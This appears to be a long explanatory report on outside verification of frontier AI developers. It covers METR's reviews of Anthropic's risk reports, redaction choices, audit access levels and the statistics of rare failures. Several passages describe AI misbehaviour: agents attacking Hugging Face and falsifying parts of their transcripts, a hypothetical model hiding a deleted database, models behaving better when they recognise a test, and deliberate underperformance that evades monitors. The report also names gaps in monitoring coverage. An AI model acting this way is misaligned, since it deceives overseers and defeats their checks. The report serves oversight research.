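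McCandlish's argument is strongest for the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. A competitor would learn a lot from seeing why. But withholding this analysis also hurts readers most, because bottlenecks largely determine whether the acceleration will continue, and readers have almost no means of testing METR's tentative conclusion. The case for hiding finer estimates of the acceleration is weaker, since a competitor would not learn how to achieve the acceleration from a more precise rate. METR said the redactions had limited its ability to communicate such estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

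The main result was not bad for business, which probably helped. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and faster progress might appeal to investors as much as it alarmed safety researchers. So Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish this figure is only modest evidence that it would let an evaluator publish a finding that made its products look unsafe.

METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor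 of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so it was not false. But none of the four grounds for withholding covers the doubt that Anthropic left out. Competitors cannot build anything from knowing that a published estimate might be slightly too low. The omission also mattered for holding Anthropic to its own safety framework. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A company that publishes an estimate should also publish how uncertain it is about that estimate.

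### Ways to publish part of the evidence

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table shows readers how much is missing and which conclusions depend on it, which matters because redactions vary greatly in importance. Lucas Sato of METR has listed what the organisation cut from its GPT-5 report, such as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and says none of it affected the conclusions. The redactions in the Anthropic assessment, however, did affect its conclusions. A table cannot describe everything, because some redactions, including some of Anthropic's, are hard to explain without revealing the information METR had to hide.

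The table would be more useful if it gave a reason for each redaction and the evaluator's opinion of that reason. METR has done part of this before. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR judged that Anthropic's public reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. For a similar review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had removed from the public version. Readers still could not see those passages, but METR had read them and could object.

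A report with no redactions can withhold as much as a redacted one. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. In its review, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out, but it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. A useful table of withheld material would therefore include evidence that the company summarised or left out, as well as any passages it deleted.

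Anthropic could also give the unredacted report to a small group with the power to act on it. A board committee has that power and already has a duty to protect the company's secrets, but it is part of the company, and its members may know too little about AI research to challenge the staff. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of its risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and thought it should request one next time.

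A regulator is more independent and can compare companies. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena METR's full report. Anthropic could object that politicians leak and that government computers attract spies. Outside evaluators face a similar problem. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, but attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Every extra copy adds some risk, so it makes sense to let a few named readers see the full report at a secure site before sending copies to a whole agency.

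Delayed release works for information that stops being sensitive. A company can publish an unreleased model's scores when the model comes out, an attack after repairing the flaw, and test questions after retiring the test. It should set the date or event in advance, because otherwise the delay can become permanent. Delay doesn't work for instructions for making a pathogen, which stay dangerous. A delay also hides more progress when progress is fast. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as quickly as before, a six-month delay hides about 11 months of progress at the old rate. Readers of the August risk report waited about 12 weeks to learn that METR thought the report understated the acceleration.

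Evaluators can also pool results from several companies. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies participating in its Frontier Risk Report, and the companies could then approve the disclosure of non-public evidence. METR had planned from the start to combine its findings about each developer into public assessments of the whole industry. Pooling protects each company's secrets fairly well and can show whether a problem is widespread, but it does little for a customer, investor or legislator who needs to know which company has the problem.

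### What to publish, test by test

The table below applies these principles to eight kinds of test or report. In the last column, "argument" means the judgement follows from the reasoning above, and a name means a source or an existing example supports it.

| Subject | Could be public | Verifier or regulator only | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Overall scores, experts' scores, thresholds, a harmless sample question | Full questions, dangerous answers, laboratory steps | The details could help someone make a weapon, and delay does not make them safe | Sample question: Reed and colleagues; the rest: argument |
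| Cyber | Scores, budgets, cost per success, flaws after repair | Working attack code, unrepaired flaws | Attackers can use the code immediately, but most flaws lose value after repair | Argument |
| Automated AI research | Rate of progress, its uncertainty, survey questions, overall conclusions | Techniques, detailed use of computing power, analysis of bottlenecks | Explanations could speed up rivals much more than a rate could | Conclusions and redactions: METR's assessment; survey questions: Redwood Research; uncertainty: argument |
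| Propensities | Rates of deception and cheating, the set-up, short extracts of reasoning | Scenarios still in use, long extracts of reasoning | Later models could learn to recognise the scenarios, and long extracts may reveal secrets | Long extracts: Sato's example; the rest: argument |
| Safeguards | Effort needed to defeat them, which protections were on, past failures | Working jailbreaks, exact filter settings, unfixed weaknesses | Readers need to know how strong the protections are, not how to defeat them | Past failures: Anthropic's example; the rest: argument |
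| Models used only inside the company | Their existence, broad abilities, main risks | Training details, release plans, exact scores until release | Internal use can cause harm before any customer sees the model | Sharing abilities: METR's 2025 proposal; the division: argument |
| Incidents | What happened, who was affected, the cause, the repair | Private data, stolen credentials, full logs | Other companies can look for the same fault | Argument |
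| Everyday harms, including to children | Methods, results by age group, failure rates, changes between versions | Users' conversations, prompts that produce abusive material | Families can act on the results, which contain little of use to attackers or rivals | Argument |

Deciding what to publish is hardest in biology. A single score for virology is fairly safe, but separate scores for many pathogens could show a criminal which ones a model would help with most. Companies should therefore publish scores for broad categories and give the detailed scores to a verifier. Comparisons between the model and human experts do not need the same caution.

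Companies should disclose past safeguard failures even when the current protections work. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had missed an 11-month gap in its classifiers, and it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Once a company has closed such a gap, attackers gain little from reading about it, while other readers learn how long a protection can fail unnoticed. Evaluators can report current weaknesses in general terms. For example, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and announced that it had found several new vulnerabilities, which helps readers judge the monitoring without showing them how to evade it.

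Companies will probably resist publishing anything about models that only their own staff use, because competitors could learn about products months early and customers cannot yet misuse these models. But METR's assessment shows that looking only at released models can be misleading. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae explains that METR reached its higher figure of 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company could announce that it is using a markedly more capable model internally, and describe the main risks, without giving the model's name or release date.

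A company may not know the cause of an incident for weeks, and its early account may be wrong, but it can publish the basic facts first and correct them later. Logs need more care because they may contain the victims' private data as well as the company's. An outside investigator who has read the logs can publish the sequence of events and quote the relevant parts, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face.

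The case for publishing is strongest for everyday harms. Results on how a chatbot responds to a lonely teenager, or to a user who mentions self-harm, contain no weapon designs or research techniques. Companies still need some caution, because prompts that make a model produce sexual material about children are as dangerous as any other jailbreak. But failure rates for each age group give an attacker nothing useful, and parents can use them to decide whether their child should have an account.

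## What an outside check can establish

Readers who cannot see the evidence a company withholds have to rely on an outsider who can. What they learn depends on what that outsider checked, because "verification" can mean any of five jobs:

- Repeating a test: an outsider runs the company's own test again on the same model, with the same questions and harness, and compares the scores. This can expose a miscalculated or invented score, but not a badly designed test, which will mislead both times.
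- Running a new test: the outsider chooses the tasks and can look for problems that the company did not consider. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was a new test. So was a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring, listed in METR's *Updates*, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found a number of new vulnerabilities.
- Reviewing an argument: the outsider reads the company's evidence and judges whether it supports the conclusion, often without running anything on the model.
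- Checking compliance: the outsider compares what the company did with what its safety framework or other promises required.
- Investigating an incident: the outsider reconstructs what went wrong and why.

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron. Its system card reports that Heron poses little biological risk because it scored 35% on 200 virology questions, while experts scored 40%. An outsider repeats the test and gets 36%, which confirms the company's figure. Another evaluator runs a new test, in which Heron can search the scientific literature and has a much larger budget, and Heron beats the experts. A reviewer who has seen only the company's evidence also objects to the company's conclusion, because the questions test factual knowledge and the danger lies in planning laboratory work. The company still passes the compliance check, because its safety framework required only that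 staff run the 200 questions and that a senior manager sign the result, and they did both. Three months later, Heron deletes a customer's database and reports that the job went well. Investigators find that it ignored an instruction and then hid the mistake, which none of the biology checks could have predicted.

A harmless model can also fail a compliance check, for example if its developer publishes a promised report a month late.

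No combination of these checks would establish that Heron is safe. Each concerns particular tests, arguments, rules or events, while "safe" is a claim about everything people might do with the model and everything it might do on its own. Safety standards for ordinary products make that claim manageable by starting from the product's intended use, likely users and operating conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that people managing the risks of general-purpose models have to look beyond intended uses. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

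No certificate in any industry promises complete safety, but people still find crash tests useful. Regulators can compare crash-test results with decades of road accidents, and they have agreed on what a car must withstand. AI evaluators have no comparable record and no settled standard. They can still certify narrower claims, for example that a named version of Heron, with its safeguards on, gave no dangerous answer in a described set of tests.

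### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. They show what an outsider can learn by examining a company's argument.

The first concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Its three general claims about Claude Opus 4 were that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

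METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but raised three objections it called significant, METR's term for objections that add real uncertainty without overturning the main conclusion. The reviewers thought the model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing it in its chain of thought. They also thought Anthropic had been too quick to rule out that the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Finally, they objected that Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison its successors' training data.

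The review also led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, several of them about whether training could have made the model's chain of thought look more innocent than it was. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR hadn't asked for details, Anthropic would probably have published a stronger claim than its records supported.

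METR still depended heavily on what Anthropic told it. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether theirs would match, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

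In March, METR (2026) similarly agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there might be more. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

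In May METR was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of its tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the most important question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

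Five of the survey participants first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their minds, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

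METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that the model was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that Anthropic's report had not given enough evidence for its conclusion.

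METR published two versions of the May review. It dropped the objection about the missing answer from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and it explained the change in an appendix. Keeping a public record of such changes is good practice, because if a reviewer publishes only its opinion of the corrected report, readers cannot tell how reliable the company's work was before anyone checked it.

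In May, METR also objected to Anthropic's main argument, that its model could not fully automate AI research, because a model could speed up research dramatically without doing so. This objection had become more important by November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company can therefore assess the danger correctly and still misjudge where it stands under its own rules. Crossing a threshold does not break a rule, but a company that doesn't realize it has crossed one may not take the precautions that the threshold is supposed to trigger. Anthropic's forthcoming analysis will cover where the company stands against its framework, according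 to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat.

The amount of work behind a review varies widely. The November review was part of an assessment with extensive access to internal data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, so later reviews may draw on more information.

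METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, and each time it found fault with the reasoning or the evidence. The simplest explanation for the agreement is that the risk was low. But these reviews cannot show how METR would respond if it thought a report's conclusion was false, or how often it would miss a false conclusion. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that METR judged the risk correctly either, because an overlooked 1% chance of disaster would most likely not have led to one.

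### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models, and in August both published the results. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could examine the underlying model.

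Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

These were new tests in the sense used above. Their main advantage was that neither company had developed its models with the other's tests in mind. They were poorly suited to ranking the two companies, because each had built its tests around its own models, which it knew far better than its rival's. In these tests, neither company inspected how the other had trained its models or made its decisions.

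### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the hacking test contributed.

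The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether similar incidents had happened before. The public could therefore learn a good deal from the inquiry about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

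The Decoder reports that METR had already said a thorough investigation would require running every model involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for signs of similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth and eventually received most of the relevant transcripts, but they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, nobody could check whether a different instruction or an easier task would have prevented the attack.

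The investigators checked whether the data they received was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. OpenAI later invited the team back and supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the source of each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other investigators could use this method when a company chooses which records they see.

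Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Greenblatt and his colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The investigators did not catch the model lying about what it had read, but they were not confident they would have noticed. The attackers had also falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The investigators were therefore less sure of their account than they would have been of a simpler incident that people could have examined by hand.

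### Why a well-run test can mislead

Weak elicitation can make even a careful test understate a model's ability. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that the same model could reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive harness, such as one that ran the model 1,000 times and took a vote. METR did not consider this dangerous, because the method would be impractical and hour-long tasks are far easier than serious sabotage.

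A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic looked inside a model for signs of this recognition. It found them in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. Recognition sometimes affects behaviour. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about whether they were being tested.

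Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it schemes in no more than 10% of real uses. If the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test result is within the limit. The 20 points are a hypothetical figure.

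Running the same test more often would not reveal the difference. Adding realistic settings would not reveal it either if the evaluator published only the average. For example, one model might be honest in every obvious test and never in ordinary use, while another is honest half the time in both. An evaluator who draws half the runs from each setting and averages the results will score both models at 50%. The evaluator therefore has to report the two settings separately, and one of them has to be realistic enough to stand in for ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that such a setting may not be available for some tasks that exist only as tests.

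Because a model may recognise that it is being tested, tests are better at showing that it is dangerous than that it is harmless. If a model has written a working exploit in a test, it can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often a model deceives people is less secure, and a claim that it deceives them less often than some limit may be entirely wrong.

Test results can fail to carry over to real use even when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user had phrased the input as a question. An evaluator who tested only questions would have reported a score that doesn't apply to the many users who phrase their input in other ways.

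Finally, a company may have a newer model than the one reviewed. METR's May review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview. The November review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed, and by then METR had already published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic tried to address this problem in its 2025 sabotage report by specifying which future models its conclusion would cover. METR agreed that Opus 4.1 qualified, partly based on information that Anthropic had redacted. Such a statement is useful, but no one can rely on it until an outsider knows how the new model differs from the old one.

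### Rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test says little about rare failures unless it is very large. Suppose an evaluator gives Heron 300 independent tasks and it never deceives the user. If Heron's true rate of deception were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets that chance equal to 5%:

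(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A model that deceives its user in 1% of tasks would therefore pass the whole test about one time in twenty. If customers used Heron a million times, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 deceptions. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000.

If no run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that Heron fails no more than once in a million uses, the evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure. This would be extremely expensive for long tasks that use millions of tokens each.

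The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the evaluator wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times, and Heron always responded the same way to a given scenario, the test would give only 30 independent results, and the upper limit would be nearly 10%. The 300 tasks must also resemble what customers do. If Heron recognises the test, the 1% limit applies only to its behaviour in tests.

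Evaluators can learn more from a small test by choosing situations in which failure is especially likely, such as a task that the model can complete only by cheating. If Heron fails more often in these situations than in normal use, then an upper limit on its failure rate in the test also holds for normal use, as Vishwarupe and colleagues explain. But it is hard to confirm that these situations make failure more likely, because the model may recognise an artificial task as a test more easily, which could make it behave better.

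Public use provides far more runs than any evaluator could pay for, and METR gave it significant weight in its reviews of Opus 4.6. If users report no problems, that is good evidence against common, obvious failures. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage or deception, because users have to notice a failure to report it. Public use also comes too late to provide evidence about a model while a company is using it only internally, before release.

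## How much access a verifier needs

Outsiders' access limits which claims they can check. Greenblatt and his colleagues, for example, could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so they could not test what would have prevented it. Much of the later debate starts from the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of the leading companies' models had little more than black-box access, which means they could send prompts and read the answers.

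Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why black-box access is not enough. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so evaluators have to guess which ones will reveal a problem. They also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box tests can therefore reveal failures but can't rule them out.

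Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access gives the verifier everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a prompt), and lets the verifier train it further. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built and uses the model.

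*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the actual system, works for every type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is doubtful for models that recognise when they are being tested. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

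### What each kind of access can check

How much more access a verifier needs depends on the claim. Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, makes seven claims about it, and checking each one requires a different kind of access.

Anyone with an account can check whether Heron, as sold, refuses a given list of dangerous requests. Reading the company's documents would not be enough, because the product may have changed since the company wrote them.

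A verifier needs a version of Heron without safeguards to confirm that it lacks the knowledge to help someone make a pathogen, because the public version may refuse to answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors access to such versions.

With the chain of thought, an evaluator can check whether Heron showed signs of suspecting a test when it behaved well, which the answers alone would not reveal. Reasoning also makes misbehaviour easier to catch. METR found that giving monitors access to it raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). But innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove good behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to, can deliberately do badly on tests in ways that evade monitors designed to catch this.

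Access to weights and internal activity helps an evaluator check a claim such as "Heron does not adapt its answers to the user's politics", an example adapted from Casper and colleagues. An evaluator could compare thousands of answers, find no difference, and still miss the wording that produces one. With access to activations, the evaluator can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence for the claim, though a better program might succeed. Evaluators who can train the model further can also look for abilities that the developer suppressed.

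*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. Because the successful team had both weights and data, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

A verifier needs Heron's training data and earlier versions to check that training did not teach it to hide misbehaviour. A model may cheat openly halfway through training and later learn to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning, so the finished version can look like one that never cheated. Charnock and colleagues cite two warning signs from real models. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Anthropic found that a technical error had made rewards depend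 partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to make that reasoning look good. Companies can provide earlier versions fairly easily, through the same remote connection as the finished model. They are more protective of training data. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have told evaluators more about it than the lowest level of access requires, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

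Testing cannot show whether managers followed the company's own procedure when they released Heron. An evaluator has to read internal documents and interview staff to find out. For example, the written policy may give the safety team the power to stop a release, while team members say in interviews that they learned of Heron's release from the news.

The deepest kind of access is to live internal systems, which lets an evaluator check whether the company's monitoring covers what Heron does inside the company. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Someone reading OpenAI's documents would have seen the percentage but not this gap. Anthropic's monitoring covered only Claude Code, its coding tool. When METR attacked that monitoring in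 March 2026, it found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from outside Claude Code. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

Deeper access does not always include the shallower kinds. For example, an evaluator may interview staff without seeing the weights. A company can refuse the access that a claim requires and make a narrower claim instead. If no outsider may test Heron without its safeguards, the company can still say that the protected version refused the listed requests, but it should not say that an outsider has confirmed that Heron lacks the knowledge.

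### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system by remote connection, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | That most of what the company says is true |
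| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the inside of several systems, samples of training records, past incidents, staff from several departments | That the parts not examined are like the rest, and that the company is not deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Years | The weights of all models, training data, any process or decision, internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
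| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the computing hardware, through several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

An AAL-1 audit might conclude that after three weeks, testers had found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can detect obvious dangers and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not abilities that appear only under sophisticated elicitation.

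At AAL-2, the auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a secret training run or a well-planned fraud.

AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment. They can use compute accounting, which tracks what a company does with its computing power. If thousands of chips were busy for a month and no known project explains it, the company may be training a model it hasn't disclosed. But when the stakes are very high, AAL-3 is not enough for someone who believes the company would cheat at any opportunity.

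AAL-4 is for that sceptic and uses methods from arms control. Auditors would inspect sites without warning, take chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels.

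The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet measured whether an AAL-2 audit catches the carelessness it should. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know auditing well but whose organisations could gain from more of it. A single label can also hide how uneven an audit was. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and access but concentrated on one question.

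### Trading access for data and computing power

Deeper access costs the company something, so it is worth knowing how much it improves an audit. Goyal and colleagues measured this in simulated audits, using the following method:

1. Choose something to detect, such as lies, and a way to score the audit.
2. Train a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. It learns from examples for which the researchers know the right answer.
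3. Vary how far into the model the probe can see, how many of the model's responses it can learn from, and how large the probe is. Size stands for the auditor's computing power.
4. Record the best score for each combination, then find combinations with equal scores. If lots of data with little access scores the same as little data with lots of access, an auditor can trade one for the other.

The lie-detection test used four models whose weights anyone can download. Each model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instruction. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

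A language model processes text through a series of layers. The table compares probes that could see none of these with probes that could see only the one closest to the output. (The figure of 0.73 is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17 from more data.)

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No layers visible | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One layer visible | 0.92 | 0.98 |

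Given 100 pairs of replies, each with one lie and one honest reply, an auditor who has 3,000 transcripts but cannot see inside the model gets about 10 pairs wrong. An auditor who has only 100 transcripts but can see one layer gets about 8 wrong, and an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and one layer gets about 2 wrong. On average, then, seeing one layer helped more than having 30 times as much data. Further layers each added 0.01 or less to the detection score, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Mistral was an exception among the four models, since more data could make up for not seeing its layers.

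The other two tasks gave different results. In one, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. More data and a larger probe helped more than greater access to the model, because the difference is already visible in the model's outputs. In the other, the probe had to detect when a company passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. With only the model's yes-or-no outputs, the probe did no better than chance, however much data it had.

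The best mix of access, data and computing power depends on what auditors want to find out, and they can sometimes trade one for another. In a discrimination audit, a company that wants to keep its model's internals secret could reasonably offer more queries instead. More queries would not be enough if the auditors suspected the company of faking its answers.

The probe learned from labelled lies, which a real auditor seldom has. The models in the study were much smaller than most frontier models, and two of the three tasks used tiny artificial classifiers. The scores show the least an auditor could achieve, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

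The largest doubt is whether the lie detector would work outside the experiment. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on average on new kinds. More data often made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds, perhaps because they had become specialised in the original one. An auditor with full access to a model could still miss a kind of lie that nobody had thought to look for.

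### Time and computing budget

A company can give a verifier full access and still prevent a thorough check by allowing too little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a minimum of 20 business days for outside evaluations. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have given evaluators more than that, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Four weeks may be enough for a narrow test, but AAL-2 requires months. A fixed deadline also discourages evaluators from following up on surprises, because they may not finish the planned work if they do. The Hugging Face inquiry needed six days on site instead of the planned two, and OpenAI had to agree to the extra visits.

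A lack of computing power can limit a verifier just as much. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI-assisted analysis in that inquiry cost about $400,000 in API credits, which few university researchers could afford. A small budget also restricts the number of tokens and queries. As described earlier, too few tokens make a model look less capable, and too few queries can't rule out rare failures.

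Information from the company can save some of this time. Evaluators who want to train a model further need settings that its developers may have spent weeks or months finding. Casper and colleagues point out that the company can share these settings. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to provide technical support and answer questions promptly.

### Working inside the company

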